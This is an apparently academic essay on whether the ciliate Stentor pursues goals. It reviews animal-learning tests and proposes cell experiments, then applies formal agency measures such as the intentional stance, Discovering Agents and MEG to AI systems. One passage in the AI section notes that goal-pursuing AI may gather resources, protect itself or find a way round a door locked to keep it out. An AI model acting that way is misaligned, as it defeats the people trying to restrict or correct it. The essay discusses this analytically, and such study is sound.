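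Papineau proposes a different test, in which a representation is decoupled if it leads to different responses when combined with different motives. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree may climb it when hungry and lie in its shade when hot. But the animal might be responding to the fruit in one case and to the shadow in the other, without using the same representation in both. Frogs seem to work that way. They use different visual information to catch prey, get round obstacles and escape from threats, and damage to the visual system can affect these abilities separately.

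*Stentor* meets only a weak version of Papineau's test. A hungry cell swallows a *Euglena* that a full cell would throw out, so the response to the same particle depends on a need. But throwing the food out doesn't use the information about it for some other end. Better evidence would be a cell that detects a solid surface and uses the same internal state to attach to it when ready to settle and to shelter behind it when a current carries an irritant. Nobody appears to have looked for anything like this.

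Pollon disputes the other half of Sterelny's contrast. He argues that even simple organisms integrate several cues, which often bear on competing needs, though he grants that many philosophers and cognitive scientists find it intuitive that the simplest adaptive systems respond to one feature each. The evidence from feeding supports him, since Stentor seems to judge particles by a combination of weight, shape and texture.

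This is a good objection to the idea of one cue per system, but it doesn't remove the difference between dedicated and reusable information. Imagine a cell that gives each particle a score,

0.5 × texture + 0.3 × shape + 0.2 × weight,

and swallows the particle if the score passes a threshold. The cell integrates three cues, yet the score does nothing except control swallowing. A decoupled representation, on the other hand, could depend on a single cue, provided that the organism could use it for several purposes.

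Information can also be sophisticated and still serve only one response. Papineau describes experiments in which rats got food by pressing a lever. They stopped pressing if food arrived just as often when they didn't press. But if a brief flash came before each of these extra deliveries, they learned to press, apparently because the flash accounted for the extra food. Sterelny and Papineau agree that even this knowledge isn't decoupled, since the rats used it only to press levers. So if a Stentor learned that bending stops an irritant, that alone wouldn't show that it could use the fact for anything except bending.

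### What "a single level" could mean

Habituation and hunger both change how a Stentor cell responds to the same stimulus. The claim that Stentor has only a single level of conditionals is therefore false if it means that the cell's response depends only on the present stimulus. Habituation is stronger evidence against this claim than the escape sequence, because the dose of irritant may have changed during the escape sequence.

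The claim could instead mean that nothing in the cell resolves conflicts between its needs. This may be true, but it is a guess, because existing observations are consistent with a fixed priority for danger, a threshold that depends on hunger, or no interaction between needs.

A third possible meaning is that Stentor doesn't represent the outcomes of its responses. On Papineau's theory, the cell's hunger may be enough to make this claim false. On the stricter view, representing outcomes would require the cell to estimate what each response would lead to and choose on that basis. No experiment has shown that Stentor does this, or that it can't. But thresholds, slow build-up, a few stored states and some random switching can account for what researchers have recorded without such estimates.

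The definition used here allows for internal states and even for a comparison between hunger and danger, so only the stricter version of this last claim is relevant to it.

### Whether more states make a new level

Someone could object that this definition is too generous. If a condition can include any internal state, perhaps every organism, including humans, has a single level. Take the woman looking for a way out of a strange room. For any fixed set of situations, we could write down what she would do in each and build a machine that looks up her response. In those situations the machine would behave exactly as she does, without containing any information about outcomes.

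When the world changes, an organism that predicts outcomes may have less to revise than one that looks up its responses in a table. Suppose an organism has 4 needs and can meet 10 situations, so that a complete table of its responses has 40 entries, and "let go" appears in 12 of them. If letting go starts to lead somewhere worse, an organism that uses the table has to change 12 entries, while one that predicts outcomes has to change only its estimate of where letting go leads, which can change its choices in all 12 cases.

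Adding a state to a rule's condition only lengthens the table of rules. To reach a new level, the organism must store what a response leads to separately from the rule that produces the response. It can then use one new fact in every decision that the fact affects. Learning from reward doesn't require this, since each altered rule can still link a condition directly to a response.

A shared mechanism could produce a similar effect. If the holdfast became harder to release, the cell would let go less often in all 12 cases at once, but also in cases where leaving would still help. An organism that predicted outcomes should change its behaviour only where the outcome has become worse. Outcome devaluation experiments look for such selective changes.

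### Parsimony

Many researchers follow the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's classic 1894 advice not to credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain its behaviour. Comparative psychologists still ask whether "low-level" explanations are enough for animals much larger than *Stentor*, such as rats that help others in distress and apes that anticipate where someone with a false belief will search (Barton and Barrett, 2025, *Embodied cognitive evolution*).

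It isn't always obvious which explanation is simpler. Sterelny argued that associations could explain some of the psychologist Tony Dickinson's experiments on rats without high-level reasoning. Papineau agrees, but points out that this explanation requires a fairly fine-grained range of drives. It uses fewer kinds of process but more internal states. If we had to keep adding states to cover each new finding, a single process that predicts outcomes would eventually be the simpler hypothesis. We are a long way from that point with Stentor, because four states or one rising quantity could produce the typical escape sequence.

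Parsimony is also no substitute for evidence. Suppose someone starts out thinking that Stentor is ten times as likely to have only conditional rules as to predict outcomes. Habituation is about equally likely on either view, so learning that Stentor habituates should leave the odds at about ten to one. The starting odds need separate support, and simplicity alone provides little, since evolution often produces mechanisms that are more complicated than necessary.

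A better reason to favour the lower explanation is that cells have well-known mechanisms for thresholds, gradual build-up and storing a state, but nobody has identified a mechanism by which a single cell estimates the results of several responses before making any of them. If biologists found one in another ciliate, the lower explanation of Stentor's behaviour would lose much of its advantage, although it would be just as simple.

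The lower-level explanations are also easier to prove wrong. For example, the hypothesis that irritation builds up predicts how changing the dose should affect the timing of each response. The hypothesis that Stentor chooses by outcome makes no definite prediction until someone specifies what the cell expects from each response and how much it values the result. A defender could adjust those assumptions to fit almost any sequence of responses.

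Marta Halina (2024) argues that behavioural evidence often fails to decide between hypotheses about animal minds. She endorses "signature testing", in which researchers look for a detailed pattern of behaviour that one mechanism would produce and rival mechanisms would not, and she recommends drawing more on neuroscience and biology. Stentor is well suited to this approach because all the relevant machinery is inside one large cell. Voltage recordings like Wood's, but from hungry and full cells given the same irritant, could show whether hunger weakens the sensory signal or raises the threshold for contraction.

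## Experiments that separate goal-directed action from fixed response

Since 1981, psychologists have had a standard test for whether a rat's action is goal-directed or a fixed response. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects food. Alternatively, the sight of the lever may trigger the press, and the food matters only because it built the habit. Watching the rat press the lever isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

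In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate a criterion they proposed in 1990. They would explain an animal's action by its intentions only if experiments show that the action follows rationally from the animal's belief that it causes a certain outcome and the animal's desire for that outcome. If it does, changing either the belief or the desire should change the action.

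### Spoiling the outcome

Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on a desire for its outcome. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had pressed for and the other group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but received no food, those with an aversion to the food they had pressed for pressed less than the other group.

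The test had to be run without food, because otherwise a rat could have pressed the lever, tasted food it now disliked, and been put off pressing. Since no rat had ever received food it disliked by pressing, a rat had to combine what it had learned about the lever with what it later learned about the food in order to press less. A general loss of appetite can't explain the result either, because the other group had a similarly strong aversion to the free food.

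Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, used a more complicated version with 16 thirsty rats. To get sugar solution, a rat had to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse. Straight after the sugar session, the team injected eight rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. The other eight got the injection six hours later, which did not make them avoid the sugar. During the sugar session, the two groups had performed the final action at almost the same rate, 6.9 and 6.5 times a minute.

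In a half-hour test without sugar the next day, the rats whose illness had come immediately performed the final action less than the others. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 250 (author's calculation). But these rats performed the earlier action as often as the others, which is odd if they wanted the sugar less and knew that getting it took both actions. In a second experiment, the earlier action declined only in rats that had tasted the sugar again between the illness and the test.

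Balleine and colleagues conclude that the action closest to the reward is open to a Pavlovian influence, which depends on what signals the reward and not on what the action achieves. A decline in the action after devaluation therefore does not satisfy the criterion by itself. According to *Actions and Habits* (2018), the belief part requires the change in value to affect the action through the action's learned relation to the outcome. This matters for Stentor because bending and contraction would both come immediately before any relief they brought.

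### Giving the outcome for free

Contingency degradation tests the belief. The experimenter keeps rewarding the action but also gives the reward when the animal does nothing. If *O* is the outcome and *A* the action, the strength of the link between them is

Δ*P* = *p*(*O* | *A*) − *p*(*O* | no *A*)

Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, trained 57 rats to press a lever for water and controlled, second by second, the probability of water with and without a press. In an invented example, a press brings water 5 per cent of the time and water never comes in a second without a press. Δ*P* is then 0.05, and a rat that presses every second gets about three rewards a minute. If the experimenter raises the probability of water without a press to 5 per cent too, Δ*P* falls to zero, and the rat gets about three rewards a minute whether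 or not it presses. Water still follows a press as often as before, so the rat can detect the change only from what happens when it isn't pressing.

According to Balleine's *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, goal-directed action in people and animals is very sensitive to this treatment. The decline is also selective, because an animal keeps performing another action whose outcome still depends on it.

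Balleine describes how rats respond to changes in value and contingency early in training but stop doing so as the lever press becomes a habit. The rat then keeps pressing for food it no longer wants, or for food that would come anyway, so the press fails both tests. Damage to the posterior dorsomedial striatum, a region deep in the brain, has a similar effect. Switching off the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum makes a well-practised press sensitive to its outcome again. Two different processes can therefore produce the same movement in one animal.

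Practice doesn't always produce a habit. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that the outcome's control over the action seemed to grow with training when rewards depended on the number of presses. An experimenter therefore has to test whether an action is goal-directed or habitual and can't infer it from how long the animal has trained.

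### What single cells have done

Dexter and colleagues note that other researchers repeatedly failed to reproduce claims that ciliates learn from the results of their actions, and that most came to doubt them. The best-known claim comes from experiments using a method from 1940, in which experimenters draw a single *Paramecium* into a narrow glass tube and time how long it takes to swim back out into a drop of water. It gets out faster over repeated trials, as if it had learned what works.

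In *Is Tube-Escape Learning by Protozoa Associative Learning?* (1994), Hinkle and Wood tested whether *Stentor* and *Paramecium* learn by association to escape from a tube. When the exit was at the bottom, the cells became faster at escaping, mainly because they spent less time swimming upwards. When the exit was moved to the top, the cells again came to spend less time swimming upwards, even though this now took them away from the exit. Because the behaviour changed in the same way wherever the exit was, Hinkle and Wood concluded that the cells were not learning by association.

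Beatrice Gelber's experiments with *Paramecium* and a wire coated in bacteria are ambiguous in a different way. Even if her controls were good enough, a cell could have learned that the wire signals food without learning that swimming to it brings food. The review by Gershman and colleagues that revived interest in her work concentrates on Pavlovian conditioning, so it mainly concerns whether cells can learn that one thing signals another.

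The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei. According to The Scientist, Audrey Dussutour's team gave it a bridge to food and coated the bridge with quinine, which it normally avoids. After several days, it grew across the bridge almost as readily as it would a clean one. The team classed the change as habituation, and repeated contact with quinine would be enough to explain it. But the mould might instead have learned that crossing leads to food. Giving some moulds a quinine-coated bridge with no food beyond it would help to separate the two explanations.

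None of these experiments lowered the value of an outcome and then tested whether the cells still responded when that outcome was withheld. Hinkle and Wood came closest to testing whether the cells believe that an action produces its outcome, and the cells failed that test.

The John Templeton Foundation describes a project on apparent purpose in two single-celled organisms, which studies how *S. roeseli* escapes and how *Amoeba proteus* hunts. The researchers chose these cases because the cells seem able to change strategy when their current one isn't working, which the researchers regard as a hallmark of purposefulness. They plan to probe the cells' behaviour in new ways and look for the molecular pathways the cells need to switch strategies. They stress that this won't establish whether cells are sentient.

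Finding those pathways would be valuable, but a cell in which irritation builds up also needs a pathway from bending to contraction. Blocking that pathway would stop the cell from switching even if the cell had no information about failure. The researchers would also have to vary which response works.

### A version for Stentor

The earlier proposal to let only bending or only reversal stop an irritant could be adapted to bending and contraction, with a swap like Hinkle and Wood's:

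1. **Settling.** Each *S. roeseli* anchors in a narrow channel of flowing water, and the experimenter watches it undisturbed for an hour. A valve can add an irritant of known strength across the whole channel, so the cell can't dodge it by bending.
2. **Training.** In one group, the irritant stops as soon as the cell bends. In the other, it stops as soon as the cell contracts. If the cell doesn't make the required response, the irritant stops after three minutes. Five minutes of clean water follow, and the cell has ten such trials.
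3. **Matched controls.** As in the earlier proposal, each trained cell has a partner with the same exposure to the irritant. A coin toss decides which member of the pair gets control.
4. **Test.** All the cells get the irritant for 20 seconds, and no response stops it. The experimenter counts the bends and contractions.
5. **Swap.** The cells that had to bend now have to contract, and the others now have to bend. Training and testing then start again.

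Contraction always brings some relief, because a closed cell draws in no irritant. When a cell in the bending group unfolds after contracting, it usually finds the irritant still there, whereas a cell in the contraction group finds clean water. The clean water comes about half a minute after the response, so a cell with a short memory might fail to connect the two. When experimenters trained *Paramecium* to distinguish light from dark, the cells showed no sign of remembering a minute later. Repeating the *Stentor* experiment with much shorter rests would therefore be worthwhile.

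The swap also addresses a weakness of matched controls. Even when cells are assigned by coin toss, a trained cell may happen to bend more readily than its partner, but it should then still do so after the swap. A cell that has learned what stops the irritant should instead bend more than its partner under one rule and contract more under the other.

The table adds the two rat tests to the design. The predictions assume that any learning lasts long enough to show.

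| Hypothesis | First training | Swap | Irritant stops as often without the response | Outcome loses its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, build-up or a state machine | No consistent difference from partners | No consistent difference from partners | No consistent difference from partners | No selective change |
| Cell repeats whatever came just before relief | More of the response that worked | Moves to the new response | May persist | No selective change |
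| Cell chooses by expected outcome | More of the response that worked | Moves to the new response | Declines | Only the response that brought that outcome declines |

The swap can't distinguish a cell that repeats what worked from one that expects an outcome, and contingency degradation is only slightly better. If the irritant often stops while the cell is resting, a cell that repeats whatever came before relief will also rest more, which may leave less time for bending. Devaluation separates these two hypotheses better.

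### Practical obstacles

The number of cells needed depends on how strongly they learn. If training raised the share that bend first from 30 to 70 per cent, about 21 trained cells and 21 partners would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A rise to only 50 per cent would require about 90 of each (author's calculation).

Keeping the cells attached is harder. In the bead experiment, the animals left after about a quarter of all contractions. A cell in the contraction group that gets relief in all ten trials must contract at least ten times, and at that rate only 6 per cent of cells would still be attached after ten contractions. To finish with 21 trained cells, the experimenter would need to start with about 370, not counting losses among the partners (author's calculation). The remaining cells would also be less likely than most to leave, which would make them a poor match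 for cells in the bending group.

A milder irritant might solve this, since Jennings's animals typically contracted a dozen times or more before leaving. The experimenter could also let a detached cell settle again and resume its training. Comparing bending with ciliary reversal would avoid most of the contractions, but the two are hard to tell apart on film.

Bending is also difficult to test, because most of the filmed animals never bent, and a cell can't learn that bending works if it never does it. The flow may also push the cell over, which could be mistaken for bending. Since Stentor bends away from its mouth side, the experimenter could count only clear movements in that direction and check how often they happen in clean water.

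Devaluing relief is the hardest problem. Illness can make a rat dislike sugar, but there is no obvious way to make a cell dislike the end of an irritation. Getting the cell used to the irritant would leave it with less to escape from, but a cell that follows the rule "if irritated, bend" would also bend less, so the result would not show whether the cell bends because of the outcome.

A possible experiment would combine relief from an irritant with food. Hungry cells would learn that bending and contraction both stop the irritant, but that only one of them is followed by prey in the clean water. That response would be bending for half the cells and contraction for the other half. The experimenter would then feed all the cells a different food until they were full, and let some of them meet the original prey in that state. In the final test, the irritant would return and neither response would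 bring prey.

If the cells choose by outcome, those that met the prey while full should now use the response that used to bring it less often, so half of them should bend less and the rest should contract less. Fullness alone couldn't explain the difference, because all the cells are full. If contact with prey had a general effect on bending, it should change bending in the same direction in both halves.

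The cell may need to encounter the prey while full for this test to work. In work that Heyes and Dickinson describe, making hungry rats thirsty changed how they worked for sugar solution only if they had already consumed the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that step, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the rats' behaviour was not intentional. The test also requires that a Stentor can learn which response brings prey, so the simpler swap should come first.

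### Whether the tests ask too much

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to the 1990 criterion. They argued that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because a researcher can always revise some other assumption instead. They also argued that the tests take too little account of the animal's evolution and natural surroundings.

Part of their argument concerned chicks that kept approaching a food bowl even though doing so made them lose food. Allen and Bekoff pointed out that the chicks still got food about 30 per cent of the time, which might have been enough for them to keep believing that approaching works.

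Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal that came before food. The food came whether or not the bird pecked, until the experimenters arranged for each peck to cancel it. The pigeon then stopped pecking, because food no longer followed the signal. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. This cycle happened twice in 40 trials. If occasional success had sustained a belief that pecking brought food, the pecking should not have returned after a run of trials in which food came only when the bird did not peck. The pigeon's behaviour makes more sense as a response to the signal.

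They also accept that a single failure proves little, as their thirsty rats illustrate. But they think the appeal to nature undermines Allen and Bekoff's argument. Evolution tends to make even unthinking behaviour look sensible in the conditions that shaped it, so an experimenter has to create conditions in which the usual response stops working. Contraction shuts out irritants in almost any pond, so watching Stentor only in ponds would never show whether it contracts in order to shut them out. The drawback of artificial conditions is that a cell may fail because it can learn only about problems it meets in nature. A test that uses prey and irritants from its own pond would therefore be fairer than one that uses electric shocks.

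Hurley warns against over-intellectualising animals in another way. She thinks an animal can have reasons for acting in one narrow context without being able to use them anywhere else. The rat tests are compatible with this, because a rat can pass them with one lever and one food and doesn't need language or a general ability to reason. A cell could likewise pass a feeding test but fail tests of its other behaviour.

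The objection is strongest when these experiments are treated as tests of goals in general. Barandiaran and his colleagues define agency by self-maintenance, and a Stentor that failed every devaluation test would still meet their conditions as well as it does now. Failure also applies only to the action tested. A rat that presses a lever out of habit may still choose other actions for their results, so a negative result for bending wouldn't settle how the cell chooses its food.

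Still, the claim that Stentor represents its goals must be refutable. Heyes and Dickinson point out that the same sort of explanation could be given for sunflowers turning towards the light and mimosa leaves reacting to touch. If a cell failed well-designed tests of escape, feeding and settling, anyone who still thought it represented its goals would have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the sunflower.

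## Using the same criteria on artificial systems

Suppose one delivery robot follows a fixed list of turns and another plans its route from a map. Both may take the same corridor to their charger every evening, but if someone locks a door on the way, only the second robot will find another route. That is useful if the door was locked by accident, but it can be a problem if someone meant to keep the robot out.

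Whether a system pursues goals or runs fixed responses also matters to people who study artificial intelligence (AI). *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system that pursues a goal competently may become dangerous when conditions differ from those its designers expected. It may also gather resources or protect itself, since both help with many goals. A system that runs fixed responses can do harm too, but it won't look for a way round an obstacle that none of its rules cover.

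### The intentional stance

Many attempts to test AI systems for goals start from an idea of Daniel Dennett's. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) sets out his three ways of predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means predicting from the laws of physics, as with a rock sliding down a slope. Taking the design stance means ignoring the physics and assuming that the thing will work as its designers intended, as most people do with a computer. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

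A biologist could predict a Stentor's contraction with some success from the flow of calcium through its membrane, from a threshold that evolution has set, or from the assumption that the cell wants to avoid harm.

Dennett thought beliefs and desires are objective patterns in behaviour, but that we can find them only by taking the intentional stance and seeing how well it predicts. Whether to treat something as an agent therefore depends partly on what the observer knows. For example, Martians who could predict every human movement from physics would not need to treat people as agents.

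The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects, in a comment on jbkjr's post, that this isn't enough for arguments about the risks of AI, which concern what a system will do in circumstances nobody has observed. Past success in predicting the system doesn't explain why the same assumption should keep working. For example, the assumption that a Stentor wants to avoid being jolted stops working once the cell habituates. jbkjr replies that we could require the predictions to hold in new situations, but grants that this would take further assumptions about how the system works inside.

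### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a record of behaviour. A "device" has a mapping from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" has something that it tries to maximise. Let *D* be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, and *G* its probability if the system is an agent. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

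*P*(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation was a lookup table that gave a response for each combination of what was in front of the triangle (six possibilities) and its last move (four). The agent explanation was that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some mistakes. The table below gives −ln *D* and −ln *G*, so a lower number means a better explanation.

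| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The straight path favours the agent explanation by about 940 to 1 (author's calculation). Random movement fits both explanations badly, but it fits the device explanation slightly better.

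Orseau and colleagues remark that a rule about turning at walls explains the wall-following triangle better than the tempting description that it "wants to avoid walls". The same caution is reasonable when watching Stentor back out of its tube. However, the only goals in the comparison were the four balloons, so the experiment didn't test avoiding walls as a goal.

The device has a simple internal state because its table includes its last move, and the table is a single level of conditionals. But the agent explanation can be the better one even when a system has no second level. Orseau and colleagues cite the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching through future moves. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and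 its goal are about equally simple to state.

The method breaks down for the choice that Stentor makes after a contraction. Suppose that the device explanation is "the cell lets go with some fixed probability" and the agent explanation is "the cell is trying to stay attached, but fails at some fixed rate". Orseau and colleagues treat every possible rate as equally likely in advance, for devices and agents alike. With only two options, both explanations then give any record exactly the same probability (author's calculation). For a record with *k* departures in *n* choices, it is

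*k*!(*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

A cell that lets go a quarter of the time behaves the same way as a cell that tries to stay but fails a quarter of the time. The bead experiment's 44 departures in 174 contractions would therefore leave the odds between the two at one to one, and a million more observations would not change them.

Kenton and colleagues criticise the method on similar grounds, since a description in terms of goals can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself when there are only a few possible behaviours. They also object that it uses only what the system actually does. Under this method, a rock that happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe might count as an agent trying to stop the water.

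### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. The rock isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't change its shape if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse choosing between two squares on an icy floor. It ends up in the square it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips into the other 25 per cent. The cheese is in the right square 90 per cent of the time and in the left square otherwise. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it chooses right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30 per cent if it chooses left (author's calculation). If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that is after the cheese should switch once it has had a chance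 to learn about the ice, while a mouse that always turns right will keep doing so.

To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter can also change the setup so that where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it gets cheese. A mouse that wants only cheese should then stop adjusting to the ice. If it still adjusts, it must value being in a particular square for its own sake.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of this definition, which it calls "functional agency". It also notes that AI researchers generally use looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans.

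Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether we include the process that created it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process does count. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A policy that is fixed after training usually doesn't count as an agent, although the training process does.

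#### The cell and its lineage

An individual Stentor seems to fail this test in the experiments that have come close to running it. Schaeffer's cells went on swallowing carmine for a month although it didn't nourish them. Hinkle and Wood's cells came to spend less time swimming upwards even when the exit from the tube was at the top. Habituation doesn't pass the test either, because the change in the cell's policy depends on the number of taps and not on what contracting achieves.

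For escape, the proposed swap between bending and contraction would be a direct test. But a cell that merely repeated whatever came before relief would also pass, so it would still take a devaluation test to show that the cell chooses by expected outcome.

The same reasoning gives a different answer for Stentor's lineage (author's application). Imagine a pond where a new predator finds contracted cells easier to catch, so that contracting at a jolt now does harm. No cell has to notice. Suppose that 1 per cent of the cells have an inherited tendency not to contract, and that they leave 5 per cent more descendants in each generation than the others. After *n* generations, the ratio of non-contracting to contracting cells is

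(1/99) × 1.05^*n*

The two types are equally common after about 94 generations, and 99 per cent of the cells no longer contract after about 188. The lineage has changed its policy because the effect of contracting changed. If contracting made no difference to survival or reproduction, the new predator would not cause this change. The lineage therefore responds to the effects of contraction, even if no individual cell can.

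The lineage adapts its cells to change less reliably than designers adapt a thermostat. Designers can work out in advance that a thermostat won't suit a new heater, whereas selection requires cells that already differ and many deaths. If no cell has a useful variation, the lineage may die out. Kenton and colleagues also assume in their formal proofs that an agent finds the best policy after every change, which no lineage can guarantee. The lineage therefore meets their informal definition better than it meets the conditions of their theorems.

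Two people could use this definition and still disagree about whether Stentor has goals, if one applies it to the individual cell and the other to the process that produced the cell. The same ambiguity has practical consequences in AI. A robot with a fixed policy may be unable to cope when conditions change, but its next version may cope after retraining.

### How much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour

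Kenton and colleagues classify a system as an agent or not. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It requires a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For a single choice between *n* options, the function predicts that the system will choose option *a* with probability

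*P*(*a*) = *e*^(*βU*(*a*)) / Σ *e*^(*βU*(*b*))

Here *U*(*a*) is the expected value of option *a*, and the sum covers all the options. The number *β* stands for competence. When it is zero the system chooses at random, and when it is very large the system almost always picks the best option. The score is

MEG = the largest possible average of [ln *P*(*a*) − ln(1/*n*)]

We average over the choices the system actually makes, and "largest" means that we use the *β* that predicts them best. The second term is what we would get by guessing at random, so the score measures how much better we can predict the choices by using the goal than by guessing.

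For example, MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that option a probability of 0.8, which results in a score of 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

#### A coin toss scores zero

Now take a Stentor that contracts again or lets go with equal probability, as in the estimate by Dexter and colleagues. If a utility function predicts contraction with probability *q*, the score before we choose the best *β* is

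½ ln *q* + ½ ln(1 − *q*) − ln ½

This is highest when *q* is one half, where it equals zero. A utility function that favours either staying or leaving does worse than guesswork, because the cell does each half the time. The best any utility function can do is favour neither, so the score is zero for every possible goal.

The result depends on two conditions. First, contracting and letting go must be the only options. If the cell could also bend, reverse its cilia or carry on feeding, but never did, a utility function that ranked contracting and letting go equally above the other three would score ln 5 − ln 2, or about 0.92 (author's calculation). Second, the choice must be random in every situation. A cell that always contracted in weak irritation and always let go in strong irritation could score as much as 0.69, even if it did each half the time overall.

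If cells let go after only a quarter of contractions, as the fuller count suggests, the score is about 0.13 (author's calculation) whether the goal is staying attached or leaving. The score is the same for both because MEG treats a system that reliably does badly by a goal as just as goal-directed as one that reliably does well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that one could make the score negative in such cases. Even then, a coin that lands heads three times out of four would score about 0.13 for the goal of landing heads.

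Tossing a coin can be a good strategy even if it scores zero. Suppose that all the cells of a clone meet the same clouds of irritant. Staying is fatal half the time, leaving is fatal the other half, and the cells can't tell in advance which it will be. Each cell has an even chance of surviving each cloud whatever it does. But if they all follow the same fixed rule, the whole clone dies the first time the rule is wrong, so its chance of surviving ten clouds is about one in a thousand. If each cell tosses a coin, about half survive each cloud, and the survivors can divide to replace the dead (author's example).

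Evolution could therefore favour a coin toss that looks, on this measure, like having no goal. The coin toss benefits the clone, whereas a single decision-maker in the models that MacDermott and colleagues use always has a non-random strategy that does at least as well. They also warn that a low score means a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, so a system with a low score may still be goal-directed.

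#### Easy goals and badly chosen variables

In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues scored the best way of crossing a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when they enlarged the target from one square to four. More policies succeed when the target is large, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

The same applies to escape. If a small cloud of carmine drifts past a Stentor in a large pond, almost any movement will take the cell out of the carmine. An experimenter who wanted strong evidence of a goal would make clean water hard to reach.

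MEG also depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator considers. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score if the "outcome" is its own behaviour, since we can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. To compute the score, a researcher must also be able to run other policies in the same surroundings, not just watch the system. That is very hard to do in a pond, though easy in a computer game.

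A cell with a single level of conditionals could score highly if its rules reliably led to one outcome. MacDermott and colleagues accept that looking inside a system might be a more reliable way to identify its goals than observing its behaviour, but in 2024 they thought that methods for doing this with neural networks were still at an early stage.

### Choosing a frame

Both of these last two approaches require someone to decide which variables matter. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of agency can avoid such decisions. They start from four conditions, taken largely from Barandiaran and his colleagues, and argue that each depends on choices that they call a reference frame. All four choices come up with Stentor (author's examples):

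- **A boundary.** The mucus tube protects the cell and comes from the cell's own secretions. We could count it as part of the organism or as part of its surroundings.
- **Being the source of its own actions.** In a model that includes only taps and contractions, the tap causes the contraction. If we add the state of the membrane, the cell contributes too.
- **A goal.** Some goal fits any behaviour. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a utility function that gives every outcome a value of zero is consistent with anything at all.
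- **Adapting to pursue the goal.** If we describe a habituating cell by its stimulus alone, its response to the same tap changes, so it adapts. If we write *r* = *f*(*s*, *q*), the function *f* never changes, and we could say that the cell doesn't adapt.

The last example makes the argument persuasive because the two descriptions agree on the facts. But an answer that depends on a frame isn't arbitrary once we have chosen the frame. A boat's speed depends on whether we measure it against the water or the bank, and someone who has chosen the bank can still get the speed wrong. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. One possibility they mention, in the spirit of Dennett, is to prefer the frame that predicts or explains most. They describe their argument as philosophical and don't offer a formal proof.

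The argument's conditions come from the self-maintenance account, but the argument is weaker against that account, because there the organism sets the boundary and the norm, regardless of what an observer chooses to measure. Examples such as a rock or a thermostat don't address this, because neither has to maintain itself.

### When an agent must have a model of the world

According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), any goal-directed agent that is capable and general enough must have learned a world model, which is information that can be used to predict how the world will respond to the agent's actions. In an artificial neural network, that information must be in the network's internal activity, because this activity determines what the network does. The result doesn't by itself settle whether Stentor represents outcomes, because it applies only to agents that are capable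 and general enough.

A betting game shows why generality matters, though it is the author's example and not the proof. A woman is about to pull a sticky drawer 100 times. She must first choose between a prize for opening it at least *k* times and a prize for opening it fewer than *k* times. If she picks the first prize for every *k* up to 70 and the second for every higher number, we can infer that she expects the drawer to open about 70 per cent of the time. With enough bets on enough drawers, we could work out much of what she knows about them from her choices alone.

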